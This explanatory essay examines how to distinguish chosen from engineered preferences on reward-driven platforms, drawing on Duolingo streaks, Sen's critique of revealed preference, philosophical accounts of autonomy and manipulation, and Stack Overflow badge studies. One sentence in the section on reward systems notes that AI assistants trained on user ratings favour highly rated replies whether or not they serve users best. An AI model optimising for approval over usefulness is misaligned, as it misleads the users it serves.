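# How to tell chosen preferences from engineered ones on platforms that reward behaviour

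## Why behaviour under rewards does not by itself show what users want

Many digital platforms reward people for using them. A language app counts the days a learner has studied without a break, a shop credits points for purchases, and a video service follows each clip with another that its software has picked for that viewer. The companies behind these services study the resulting behaviour and treat much of it as a record of preference, assuming that people who keep coming back like what they find. That is sometimes right, but a reward gives people an extra reason to do something, and their behaviour looks the same whichever reason led to it.

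The same activity can come from a chosen preference or an engineered one. A chosen preference rests on the person's own evaluation of the thing, though philosophers dispute what that requires. An engineered preference exists because a designer created it in a way that bypassed that evaluation. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have developed tests that help tell the two apart, and most involve changing the reward and watching what people do next.

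### The main reward systems

A reward system is any feature that gives users something for a behaviour the platform wants. Points are a running total of completed actions. A badge is a mark on the user's profile for reaching a threshold, such as a hundredth answer on a question-and-answer site. A streak counts consecutive days of activity and resets to zero after a missed day. *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* (2022) describes how the language app Duolingo combines all three with leaderboards, which rank learners against each other. Loot boxes, common in video games, hold random prizes that players discover only on opening them. Loyalty points give shoppers credit towards later purchases from the same firm.

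Other features reward people less visibly. A default is the option that takes effect if the user does nothing, such as a setting that plays the next episode automatically. Its reward is the effort it saves. A ranked feed orders posts or videos by how software predicts each user will respond, so the reward for scrolling is the next item. *Recommended Selves* (2026), by the philosopher Étienne Brown, reproduces a simplified scoring formula in which a predicted share counts ten times as much as a predicted "like". Developers train some AI assistants on users' ratings of their replies, which makes highly rated kinds of reply more common, whether or not they serve the user best.

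In early 2026, more than 10 million of Duolingo's roughly 50 million daily users had a streak of at least 365 days, according to PocketGamer.biz's *More than 10 million Duolingo users have a 365-day streak* (2026). Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo* reports that daily users reached 58.7 million in the second quarter, and that management partly credited a one-time "Streak Revival" campaign for the faster growth. Some of what looks like demand for language lessons may therefore be demand for streaks, though these totals do not show how much.

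### Revealed preference and Sen's objection

Inferring what people want from their behaviour has a respectable origin in economics. Revealed preference, as Da Silva and Bonini explain in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (2026), infers preferences from observed choices instead of taking them as given. If a shopper buys tea when she could have afforded coffee, she has revealed a preference for tea.

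The inference works only if a person's choices are consistent, and the usual condition for this is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Let C(A) be the options the person would choose from a set A. If x and y are both in A, and x is in C(A), then for any other set B that contains x, y can be in C(B) only if x is too. For example, someone who picks tea when coffee is available should not reject tea for coffee when both are available on another day.

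Inferring preferences from behaviour appealed to economists partly because they no longer had to know what people were thinking. Ian Little, whom Nuno Martins quotes, held in 1949 that if a person's behaviour is consistent, one can explain it by reference to behaviour alone. Platforms have practical reasons to rely on behaviour too. People produce far more clicks and viewing times than ratings, nobody has to guess what a user means by three stars, and the data record what users do rather than what they say they do. *Agentic AI* (2026) credits this argument to Hu, Koren and Volinsky in 2008, and describes how the large platforms came to rely on dwell time (how long a user stays on an item), completion, shares and comments.

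All this assumes that people choose what they prefer. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), and again in *Rational Fools* (1977), that choices alone cannot identify what lies behind them. Brown illustrates the objection with a smoker lighting a cigarette. An observer cannot tell whether the smoker is peacefully enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen wanted economists to use further evidence, including introspection and discussion.

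Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) rejects the idea that choices can be consistent or inconsistent by themselves. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his example, a dinner guest named Erna is offered the last apple in the basket or nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her choices break the weak axiom, since she picks nothing over the apple in one case and the apple over nothing in the other. Yet in both cases she follows the sensible rule of leaving the last piece of fruit for somebody else. An observer can see that she is consistent only by knowing this rule, which is not part of the choices themselves.

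Brown applies the objection to platforms. Suppose a user skips one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds. She may enjoy such videos and want more of them. Or the second video may have caught her eye even though she has no preference between the two, would rather see more like the one she skipped, or thinks both a waste of time. She may have been hate-watching, or not watching at all because her spouse had started talking to her. The log shows the same twelve seconds in every case, and a recommender that uses only such signals will respond with more videos like the second. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which compares AI preferences with user engagement, does not equate engagement with preference because exposure, timing, the author's identity, ranking and community norms also affect engagement.

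Defenders of revealed preference can account for rewards by including them in the description of the options. Someone who studies to protect a streak does reveal that she prefers a lesson and an unbroken streak to no lesson and a broken one. That may be all a company needs to know to forecast tomorrow's log-ins with the same rewards in place, but it doesn't show that she likes the lessons or is better off for taking them. Sen pointed out that people also act from commitments such as traditions, habits and moral maxims. According to the encyclopedia's entry, one can therefore read preferences as judgements of a person's own welfare or as the basis of her choices, but not as both at once.

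### A learner on day 300

If a learner has completed at least one lesson a day for 300 days in an app that displays her streak, her behaviour fits at least five explanations. She may like learning the language. She may be practising to keep the streak going. Practice may have become a habit that bedtime triggers with little thought. She may have started practising for the streak and come to like learning. Or she may continue while wishing that she did not.

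The explanations predict different responses from her if the app removes the counter, if it lets her turn it off, and if someone asks her about it.

| Explanation | The counter vanishes | She may switch it off | Somebody asks her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes learning | She studies about as much, perhaps skipping the odd day | She hardly cares, and her study does not depend on it | She talks about the language and approves of the time spent |
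| She works for the counter | She does much less, or stops | She keeps it on | She talks about the number, perhaps quite happily |
| Practice has become a habit | She goes on while the usual cue remains | She leaves the setting alone | She has no ready reason |
| She came to like learning through the counter | She goes on | She hardly cares, or keeps it out of fondness | She likes learning now and remembers starting for the number |
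| She continues but wishes she did not | She stops, perhaps with relief, unless habit carries her on | She switches it off, if that is easy | She would rather spend the time on something else |

Taking the reward away and comparing behaviour with what it was before, or with that of users who keep it, is a removal test. If she stops, it counts heavily against the idea that she was there for the language. It cannot tell a contented collector of days from someone who wanted to be free of the whole thing, because both stop. Nor does carrying on prove a love of learning. Habit predicts the same at first, and the two come apart only later, when a holiday or a new phone disturbs the cue. (If the cue was the app's own streak reminder, habit may fail on the day the counter goes.)

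The off switch is better at finding regret, but not using it is weak evidence of anything. Most people never visit most settings, and a learner who regrets the streak may still be reluctant to erase 300 days of it. Regulators may soon make such switches common. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would add one for addictive features, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission published the proposal on 11 November 2026, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) noted the next day that Parliament and Council had yet to take positions.

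Asking users what they want has weaknesses too, because answers are also behaviour, and a wish for privacy or status can influence them. Still, people can often report things that a log leaves out. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) combined surveys of young American adults with a task in which they built news feeds for imagined people according to stated values. It found that ranking by stated preferences was a promising complement to ranking by engagement. The participants' comments suggested that engagement measures persist because they suit the platforms' incentives, not because they reflect what users value.

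### Bought, discovered, changed, regretted

The learner who works for the counter is responding to the app's reward, and her view of the language may not have changed at all. This is steering, a change in what a user does, or how much, caused by a reward still to be earned. It should fade once there is nothing left to earn. Calling it an engineered preference for learning would be a mistake, because she may have no preference for learning at all.

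The learner who came to like the language through the counter is harder to classify, because the streak could have affected her in two ways. It may have kept her practising long enough to discover that she was always the sort of person who would enjoy reading a menu in Spanish. Or it may have changed her taste, so that she now values something she would not have valued after the same lessons without it. Removing the counter on day 300 cannot distinguish these cases from each other, or from a learner who liked the language from the start, because all three learners would carry on. The first two cases differ in what would have happened if she had taken the same lessons without a counter, since a discovered taste should have appeared anyway.

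The learner may be unable to tell by introspection whether she values the lessons or the rewards. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) argues that people often need experience to learn what they value, and that what they can learn depends on which things they have experienced together. Some patterns of consumption reveal preferences, while others sustain a bias or prevent learning. Suppose her enjoyment of an evening is a + b, where a comes from the lesson and b from the reward. If every lesson comes with a reward, and no reward comes without a lesson, she only experiences the sum. An evening would feel the same to her whether a = 5 and b = 1 or a = 1 and b = 5. A week of lessons without rewards would teach her more than another 300 days with them, because she would experience a on its own.

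Regretted use lacks endorsement, which means approving, on reflection, of both having a desire and acting on it. A person can regret a habit that no designer planned, such as reading novels until three in the morning, and can endorse one that a designer did plan. Regret therefore suggests that her behaviour does not reflect her considered wishes, but it does not by itself show who or what produced the behaviour.

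Real users do not fit neatly into these groups, and one person's account of one app can include liking, habit, steering and regret. In *I love Duolingo, but its XP Boosts are driving me mad* (2026), the journalist Aamir Siddiqui says he has enjoyed learning Chinese words and chess tactics in the app for more than a year, and he credits the streak with helping him build a learning habit. But the streak now makes him anxious, which he blames on a prize that appears after a short lesson and triples the points for the next ten minutes, just when a tired learner meant to stop.

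Matt Horne, a colleague at the same outlet, reports in *Survey shows Duolingo’s latest course overhaul has a majority of users disgruntled* (2026) that he had kept up a streak of almost 1,200 days. He thought the app was useful but nowhere near able to teach a language by itself. In his poll of readers, more than half disliked recent changes to the courses, yet most refused to quit. Readers who answer such a poll are not a fair sample of learners. But a count of active users would miss this discontent because it doesn't distinguish disgruntled users who stay from satisfied ones.

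### Experiments and prices

To measure the counter's effect, researchers need to know how the same people would have behaved without it. A randomised experiment comes closest to showing this. Researchers choose at random who keeps the counter and who loses it, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. In an invented example, 2,000 learners have reached day 300 and half of them lose the counter. A month later, those who kept it average 6.5 lessons a week and the others 3.9. The counter therefore accounts for 2.6 of the 6.5 weekly lessons, or 40%.

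Different patterns of behaviour could produce the same average drop of 40%. Perhaps 40% of learners stopped altogether and the rest carried on as before, or perhaps everybody cut back by 40%. The first pattern suggests that some learners worked only for the counter, or were glad of an excuse to leave, while the majority did not need it. The second suggests that each person had mixed motives. Researchers have to look at the whole spread of responses to tell which it was. A test that starts on day 300 is also too late to show how tastes formed, so to study that, researchers would have to assign learners at random on day one.

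In a natural experiment, something other than the researchers changes who gets the feature, and the researchers study what happens. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (2020), for instance, found that many developers stopped streaking after the code-sharing site GitHub removed its streak counters. Such events involve real users who do not know they are in a study, but the comparison is weaker. If a site drops a feature for everyone on the same day, no users still have it to serve as a comparison group, so researchers must argue that nothing else that happened around then explains the difference.

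Researchers can also use money to measure what people want. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give to get something, and willingness to accept is the least she would take to go without it. People have nothing at stake when they answer a hypothetical question, so careful studies make the offer real. The economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed a common procedure for this in 1964. The learner names the smallest sum for which she would give up her counter for a month, and a computer draws a price at random. If the price is at least as high as her figure, she gets that price and loses the counter. Otherwise she keeps the counter and gets nothing.

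She does best by asking for her true minimum. Suppose that is $12 (again an invented figure). If she asks for $20 and the draw is $15, she misses a deal she would have welcomed. If she asks for $5 and the draw is $8, she sells the counter for less than it is worth to her. A learner who wants the counter gone might give it up for nothing, or even pay to lose it, so a study designed to detect regret has to allow for negative prices.

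If researchers ask for a price for the whole app, the answer combines how much the learner values the lessons with how much she values the counter, just as her evenings on the app do. Asking for separate prices for the app with and without its counter begins to separate the two. Even then, the prices reflect her preferences on day 300, and she can put as high a price on something the counter led her to want as on something she wanted before she started.

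## What makes a preference a person's own

Whether a learner's liking for Spanish is chosen or engineered depends on what makes a preference a person's own. Philosophers mostly discuss this as a question about autonomy, or self-government. They agree on the clearest threats to autonomy, and their favourite examples are brainwashing and addiction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002). But they disagree about why these are threats. Some look at whether a person approves of her desire, and others at how she acquired it. Experimenters often ask instead whether she would still have the desire without the influence.

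### Endorsement

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire. If he also wants that craving to stop making him smoke, he has a second-order desire.

1. A person can take sides among her own desires, wanting some of them to move her and others not to.
2. The side she takes represents her point of view, which a bare craving does not.
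3. A preference is her own if it agrees with her point of view.
4. So a preference is her own if, on reflection, she wants it to move her.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug but does not want to act on his craving. Frankfurt says such a person is moved by "a force other than his own", a phrase quoted in course notes from Pomona College. On a strict version of the view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a willing addict who is content to act on her craving governs herself even if she could not resist the drug. Frankfurt also describes a wanton, who has conflicting desires but does not care which one he acts on. Many people scrolling in a queue are probably wantons for those few minutes. If an experimenter asks them whether they approve of scrolling, they will answer, but they may form the opinion only because she asked.

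The obvious counterexample to the endorsement condition is a person whose approval of a desire was implanted along with the desire. In 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), somebody manipulates Beth into wanting to study and into wanting to have that desire. She meets the condition, yet many people would hesitate to call the desire hers. Anyone able to implant a desire could also implant approval of it. No platform has such powers, but an app that keeps congratulating learners on their discipline is influencing their approval as well as their habits.

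Gerald Dworkin, who held a similar view to Frankfurt's, added a condition to deal with this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he argued that someone who identifies with his motives may still lack autonomy if he does so because of other people's decisive influence. Under this condition, Beth doesn't count as autonomous. But the condition also requires an account of which influences are the wrong kind, since other people partly shape everyone's outlook.

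### The fox and the grapes

People can also come to approve of what they have because they cannot get anything else. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach a bunch of grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fox to explain adaptive preferences, which change to fit what a person can get, through a process she neither notices nor controls. Elster was arguing against utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, because he doesn't want them.

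Suppose a social network replaces its chronological feed, which showed friends' posts in the order they wrote them, with a ranked one. One user complains for a month and then decides that she never much cared for the old feed. She likes the ranked feed and approves of liking it. On the endorsement view, this preference counts as her own, and if the company surveyed her, she would say she was satisfied. But she is satisfied because the company took the alternative away, so using her satisfaction to defend the removal would be circular.

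Adapting can be sensible. A runner with ruined knees may deliberately cultivate a love of swimming. Elster calls this character planning and does not object to it, since the runner knows what she is doing and why. He suggested separating adaptation from learning by checking whether the preference reverses when circumstances do. A fox who had once eaten the grapes and disliked them would leave them alone if the branch dropped, whereas the fox in the fable would probably eat them. The social network could offer the old feed again to a random group of contented users and count how many switch back. This test would miss some users who had adapted, because by then they would be used to the new feed and might not bother to switch.

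### Choice blindness

Even if approval is the right standard, researchers usually have to ask people about it, and people can be surprisingly bad at reporting on their own choices. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on three of these he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

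Participants noticed 46 of 354 switches at the time, or 13%. Including cases where they claimed afterwards to have suspected something, the figure was at most 26%. In the other cases, people explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the substituted face had, such as earrings. The researchers named the effect choice blindness. In 2010, Hall, Johansson and colleagues tried a similar trick with jam and tea on supermarket shoppers, who detected no more than a third of the switches.

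The experiments show that a fluent, specific explanation of why someone likes a thing is not proof that the reasons came before the choice, or that the person made a choice at all. They do not show that people have no real preferences. The participants were judging strangers' faces and had little reason to care about the outcome, and some may have forgotten which face they picked. A language learner is unlikely to accept a switch from Spanish to Hungarian.

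The effect can also outlast the conversation. Johansson and colleagues reported in 2014 that people who had accepted a switched face as their choice were more likely to pick that face when they chose again. An app that shows a learner a record of her devotion could similarly lead her to explain it as a choice and then live up to it. Researchers who want to know whether she endorses her use should therefore ask before showing her the record, and ask again some weeks later. It also helps to check whether she acts on her answer when that means giving something up.

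### How the preference came about

Historical accounts grew out of the endorsement view. As Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, describes, the philosopher John Christman started from Frankfurt and Dworkin and added the process by which a person acquires her beliefs and desires. The main argument for doing so uses what philosophers call psychological twins:

1. Two people can have exactly the same desires, and approve of them equally, although one grew into them and somebody implanted them in the other.
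2. Only the person who grew into her desires has them autonomously.
3. Nothing about the two women's present minds explains this difference.
4. So whether a desire is a person's own depends partly on its history.

According to Weimer's *Beyond History* (2009), Frankfurt appears to have rejected the claim that only one twin is autonomous. Other critics look for some present ability that the manipulated twin must lack, such as the ability to examine her new values. Weimer replies that a clever manipulator could leave that ability intact but make the implanted values so central to her identity that she usually judges everything else by them and seldom examines them.

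Those who accept the argument still have to decide what in the history matters. On Christman's original account, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had she done so. Her reflection must also be free of inhibiting influences and self-deception, and be minimally rational. The test in his later version is whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting at length on it in light of how it arose. If the learner found out that the company had tried a dozen versions of the streak reminder and kept the one that brought the most people back, and such reflection then left her alienated from her wish to practise, the wish would fail this test.

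A person asked whether she accepts how she acquired a preference has to answer with the mind she has now. Weimer argues that two people with identical present minds would give the same answer, however different their pasts. Beth might be delighted to learn that somebody had brainwashed her into loving study. So a thoroughly manipulated person can still pass a test designed to take history into account.

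Alfred Mele avoids this by looking at how a person acquired a value. For Mele, she is compelled to have it if, among other things, the process bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, including her capacities to assess her values rationally and revise them, and left her practically unable to shed it. Beth counts as compelled, however grateful she is. Few users of a language app would, since most could stop caring about their streak with a little effort or after a fortnight abroad. A preference can be engineered without being compelled in Mele's sense, because engineering requires bypassing these capacities but doesn't require leaving the person unable to shed the preference.

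A good history is not enough either, as Mele's own example of Alice shows. Alice studies addiction, and after careful reflection she makes herself a heroin addict to experience it directly. Later she decides that the experiment is too dangerous, but she cannot get rid of the craving, even though nobody bypassed her judgment in creating it. Weimer concludes that people must both acquire and maintain a preference autonomously. Some learners are in a mild version of Alice's position because they deliberately turned on a streak to make themselves practise and later wish they could stop caring about it.

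### Whether it would survive without the influence

Counterfactual stability is the criterion closest to what experimenters do. The argument for it is short:

1. A designer's influence produced a preference only if the person would lack that preference without the influence.
2. A preference is engineered only if a designer's influence produced it.
3. So a preference that she would have anyway is not engineered.

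A preference may be chosen even if the person would never have formed it without a platform's counter. A pianist's father, for example, might have given her a coin for every half-hour of practice. Without the coins she would never have learned to play, but she has since had decades to evaluate the piano for herself, and at forty she plays for an hour a day because of what she hears in the music.

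An influence can also produce a preference that the person would have acquired without it. Suppose two companies are both about to hook the same teenager on collecting random prizes, and one gets to him a day earlier. That company produced his taste for collecting them, but without it he would have acquired the same taste from its rival. Philosophers call this pre-emption, and it matters in markets where every app copies the others' rewards. An experiment that removes one app's counter may show no effect because the user's other apps have counters too.

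One could remove all the rewards at once, but then it is harder to know what to compare the learner with. She might have taken the same lessons without a counter, used a textbook, or never thought of Spanish at all, and her preference could survive in some of these cases but not others. (Economists face a related dispute when they look for a "true" preference behind choices that change with the default.) In an experiment, researchers choose the comparison by giving the control group a specific alternative, so the result shows only whether the preference depends on having the counter rather than that alternative.

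### Everything comes from somewhere

A sceptic may doubt that chosen and engineered preferences differ. Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) concedes that no person is self-made. If outside causes make a preference less one's own, a love of Spanish that came from a grandmother is no more one's own than one that came from a counter. Incompatibilists accept a conclusion of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that people do not govern themselves at all if causes beyond their control fully explain what they do. Even if that position is right, it cannot help anyone tell the two preferences apart, because it treats both the same way.

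The usual reply is that the kind of process matters, because some processes engage a person's judgement and others bypass it. But the encyclopedia points out that an account is incomplete if it merely stipulates that certain influences interfere with a person's reasoning. One way to complete it is to ask whether the process leaves her responsive to the reasons she has. Another is to ask whether other people have undermined the self-respect or self-trust she needs to form her own view.

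Sensitivity to reasons does distinguish the grandmother from the counter. If the grandmother's stories had been dull, the child would probably not have taken to the language. The counter goes up by one whether the learner has understood the subjunctive or tapped through an easy review without paying attention. So a preference formed through the counter, unlike one formed through the stories, need not depend on whether Spanish has any value for the learner. The contrast is a matter of degree, since grandmothers also reward children with sweets, and a counter may keep someone studying long enough to notice that the lessons are good. But it gives the reply some content, and researchers can test it by varying the quality of the lessons and seeing whether people's liking for them changes.

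### Is an open streak counter manipulative?

If a designer manipulated someone into a preference, that seems a good reason to call it engineered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but it is unclear whether everything between those two counts as manipulation. A streak counter is a useful test case because the learner can see it on her home screen and guess why it is there.

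Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions, which typically exploits some weakness in how she makes them. An influence counts as open if she could work out roughly what it is for, as smokers can with a graphic warning on a packet, even if she does not understand the psychology behind it. By this standard an ordinary streak counter is not manipulative. Susser and his colleagues also do not consider it manipulative to tell Uber drivers that they are a few dollars short of an arbitrary earnings target, but they would worry if the company secretly matched the targets to drivers' unpaid bills. Similarly, a streak reminder would become manipulative if the app secretly timed it for the moments when the learner was least able to resist.

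Michael Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021) rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden. In one of his examples, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her how sick with fear her parents will be. She can see what he is doing, but she still cancels out of guilt. Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that she either could not resist, which makes it coercion, or could have resisted and acted on a bad reason. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, a salesman's trick stops being manipulation as soon as the customer sees through it, although the salesman has done the same thing. The definition also makes it tempting to educate users when restraining companies may be the better remedy.

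Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. On his account, a manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether the method reveals to her any reasons she has for it. Klenk applies this to notifications from the meditation app Headspace. They are manipulative if the designers would have sent them to increase use even if they had not revealed reasons for being mindful. Whether the streak counter is manipulative then depends on why the company keeps it. A product team that tracked only how many users returned, and never checked whether the counter helped them see the point of practising, would be manipulating them openly.

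Robert Noggle argues in *Manipulation* (2025) that manipulation works by inducing mistakes. In his earlier work, these included false beliefs, faulty desires and faulty emotions. On this account, a streak counter can be manipulative for one language learner and not for another. A learner who thinks a 300-day streak means she is nearly fluent in Spanish has a false belief. One who knows better, but cuts short a visit to a sick friend to save the streak, is giving it more weight than it deserves. One who simply enjoys watching it grow has made no mistake. The case is harder when the streak has replaced what a learner wanted from the language, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. Calling that a mistake requires some standard for what she ought to care about.

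Klenk's definition is the broadest, and he accepts that it covers much of ordinary commerce. He does not think that manipulation is always wrong; parents of young children do it routinely. But he defines only manipulative action, and leaves open what makes a person manipulated. A careless company may have a user who loves Spanish for excellent reasons and barely notices the counter. Noggle's account is more useful for judging her preference, because researchers can look for mistakes in users, whereas evidence about the company's motives mostly bears on its conduct.

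Designers may also produce an effect that nobody intended. In 2018 black users reported that Netflix seemed to be recommending films to them by race, and Brown treats this as an unplanned result of software that uses whatever patterns predict engagement. If manipulation requires an aim, nobody manipulated these users, but their tastes could still have changed in a way that bypassed their judgement. Whether to call such a change engineered depends on whether a designer who sets up a process has also arranged its outcome.

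### Feeds and second-order desires

Brown's *Recommended Selves* applies the endorsement view to social media. Brown holds that authenticity includes acting on desires one reflectively endorses, which he calls volitional alignment. A lawyer who took up the profession to please her parents but would rather be a painter lacks it, even though she wants to go to work enough to turn up every day. Brown argues that clicks, viewing time and the other signals behind feeds correlate poorly with second-order desires, as his example of the twelve-second video illustrates. He concludes that feeds built on these signals foster misalignment by design.

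The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. If viewing time carried no information about what a user endorses, a feed that relied on it would do no better or worse than chance. Suppose a user would approve of watching 500 of the 1,000 videos available. A feed of 50 chosen without regard to her approval would contain about 25 of these. To push her away from what she endorses, it would have to contain noticeably fewer, say 15. That would happen if the videos that hold her attention tend to be the ones she would rather not watch. This is plausible for clickbait, which Brown uses as an illustration, but much less so for a feed of piano tutorials.

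Platforms also make some corrections. The scoring formula that Brown reproduces subtracts ten times the probability that a post is clickbait and seven times the probability that it is low-quality news. Researchers could test whether such penalties are large enough by mixing videos from a user's feed with random ones from the same pool and asking which she is glad to have watched, without telling her which came from her feed.

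Feeds can also affect second-order desires, which is a deeper difficulty. Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man in a long marriage to a woman, who sees a lot of LGBTQ+ content in his feed and comes to want to explore that side of himself. Something similar happened to the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after streaming services kept suggesting series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. Brown welcomes this, because authenticity also requires self-understanding, and he thinks a feed can prompt people to ask questions about themselves that only they can answer.

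But a feed could also produce alignment by changing what people approve of. A user who is ashamed of watching celebrity gossip all evening might eventually come to see herself as a gossip lover. Her first- and second-order desires would then agree, just as Hao's do. Brown describes a related danger through his character Farah, a progressive Muslim who is shown posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She infers that she must be behaving like one, so she sees less of her family, but the software may have been responding to her London neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants feeds to explain which similarities lie behind a recommendation. An explanation would correct Farah's mistake, but the gossip fan has made no such mistake. Deciding whether her new self-image is her own requires asking how she acquired it, which volitional alignment does not cover.

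Brown would also give users more control, for example through recommenders they can talk to. He admits that this might prevent discoveries like House's, since she probably would not have requested playlists for a side of herself she had not yet recognised. A feed that served only the desires people already endorse would make those desires more stable without making them better informed.

### What to measure

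Each criterion requires different data. In the table, the user is the learner with the streak, and the preference is her liking for the lessons.

| Criterion | What an experimenter would measure | Evidence that the preference is not her own |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Whether she approves of wanting to practise, on several occasions and before she sees any record of her use | She disapproves, or her answer changes with what she believes she chose |
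| Adaptation | What she does when an option that the app withdrew comes back | She returns to it at once |
| History (Christman) | Approval among users who learn how the company developed the counter, and among users who do not | Approval falls among those who learn of it |
| History (Mele) | How tastes form in new users who get time and information to evaluate the lessons, and in those who do not | The taste appears only where users had no real chance to evaluate |
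| Sensitivity to reasons | Liking for better and worse lessons with the same counter | She likes both equally |
| Counterfactual stability | Liking for the same lessons among users who had a counter from the first day, and among users who never had one | Only users who had the counter like the lessons |

Imagine that researchers tell a random half of 2,000 long-standing users how the counter was developed, and that 71% of the informed users still approve of wanting to practise, against 73% of the rest. This result would give little reason for concern under Christman's test. But if the counter had shaped users' standards as well as their tastes, they would probably have given the same answers. To check for that, the researchers would have to recruit people who have not yet used the app and record what they want from a language before their first lesson.

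## Badges and streaks: what users do when the reward is reached or removed

A badge for casting 600 votes gives a user a reason to keep voting only until the 600th vote. Researchers can therefore compare her behaviour before and after the award without taking anything away from her. Much of this work uses Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that has more than 100 kinds of badge and records the time of every action.

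### A model of steering towards a badge

Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013), in *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, modelled a user who likes to divide her time in a certain way but also wants badges. At each step she might ask a question, answer one, vote, or do something away from the site, which the model calls the life-action. Her preferred mix, p, gives the probability of each when no badge is at stake. She may choose a different mix, x, for her next action. If a is the record of how many actions of each kind she has taken so far, her utility is

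U(a) = V(a) + θ · E[U(a′)] − g(x, p)

V(a) is the value she gets at every step from the badges she already holds. E[U(a′)] is her expected utility from the position a′ she reaches with her next action, given the mix she has chosen. The model multiplies this by θ, the probability that she stays on the site for another step, so a distant badge is worth less to her than a near one. The last term, g(x, p), is the penalty for departing from her preferred mix. In their calculations, Anderson and colleagues add up the squared differences between x and p, so the penalty starts small and rises steeply as the departure grows.

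In the model, the user chooses the mix of actions that gives her the highest utility. Before she earns the only badge on offer, extra votes bring it sooner, and each vote matters more as she gets closer. Once she has the badge, she keeps its value whatever she does next, so departing from her preferred mix, p, would only lower her utility. The model therefore predicts that she returns to p immediately.

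An invented example shows why. Suppose that 20% of her actions are normally votes, and that after each action she has a 1% chance of leaving for good. If she keeps to this mix and is 25 votes short, her chance of ever earning the badge is about 29%, and one more vote raises it by about 1.5 percentage points. If she is one vote short, her chance is about 95%, and the next vote adds almost 5 points. Changing her preferred mix by the same amount helps her about three times as much when she is one vote short, so she changes it more. The extra votes partly replace other actions on the site and partly replace time away from it.

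In simulations with the model, a well-placed badge added more activity when users liked the rewarded action less. Without a badge, one simulated user would have taken only about five such actions during her time on the site, yet the most effective threshold for her was 75. Her action count under that badge would be a very poor guide to what she likes.

The basic model assumes that p never changes, so it cannot represent someone who starts voting to earn a badge and comes to enjoy voting. We need data to find out whether users actually return to their earlier behaviour.

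### Voting on Stack Overflow

Anderson and colleagues compared these predictions with the site's records from July 2008 to December 2010. They studied two badges for voting on posts. Civic Duty takes 300 votes of any kind, and Electorate takes 600 votes on questions. Users can see how many votes they still need. For each badge, they lined up the earners' histories with the day of the award as day 0 and averaged the number of actions per day.

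Users cast substantially more of the votes that counted toward a badge before they earned it, then almost at once returned to near their earlier rate. Most of their other activity stayed steady, so they were doing more on the site overall. But they voted less on answers as they approached the Electorate badge, and seem to have moved some of their effort from answers to questions.

Users' votes on questions were also significantly more favourable before they earned the Electorate badge than afterwards. A user hurrying to reach 600 votes may upvote questions without reading much of them. If so, her votes in those weeks are weaker evidence of what she thinks of the questions, and any software that learns from votes will learn the error.

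The averages are harder to apply to individuals. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers included only users who were active for at least 60 days before and after the award, which excluded anyone who quit as soon as they got the badge. An average can also rise either because everyone votes a little more or because a few people vote much more.

### A bump that nobody caused

Lining up users' activity histories by the day they earned a badge produces a peak even when nobody has changed pace. Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2022) call this phantom steering in *The phantom steering effect in Q&A websites*.

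Suppose a user has never heard of the badge and votes at random, at a steady average of one vote a day. Her daily count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of events that happen independently at a constant rate. She earns the badge on the day of her 600th vote. That day must have at least one vote, and a day with two votes is twice as likely to contain the 600th as a day with one.

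| Votes in a day | Share of all days | Share of award days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 36.8% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 18.4% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 8.0% |

To find the average for the award day, let X be the number of votes on an ordinary day, with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the award day has m votes is proportional to m times the chance that an ordinary day does:

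P(award day has m votes) = m · P(X = m) / μ

Multiplying each m by its probability and adding up gives

E[X²] / μ = (μ² + σ²) / μ = μ + σ² / μ

In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so when μ = 1 the average on the day of the award is 1 + 1/1 = 2. A chart of many such users would show voting double on that day, although the badge influenced none of them. Hoernle and colleagues proved that the formula holds as the threshold becomes large, provided daily counts have an upper limit.

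The peak is higher for people who vote in bursts. Someone who casts ten votes on one random day in ten, and none on the others, also averages one vote a day, but her award day always has ten votes.

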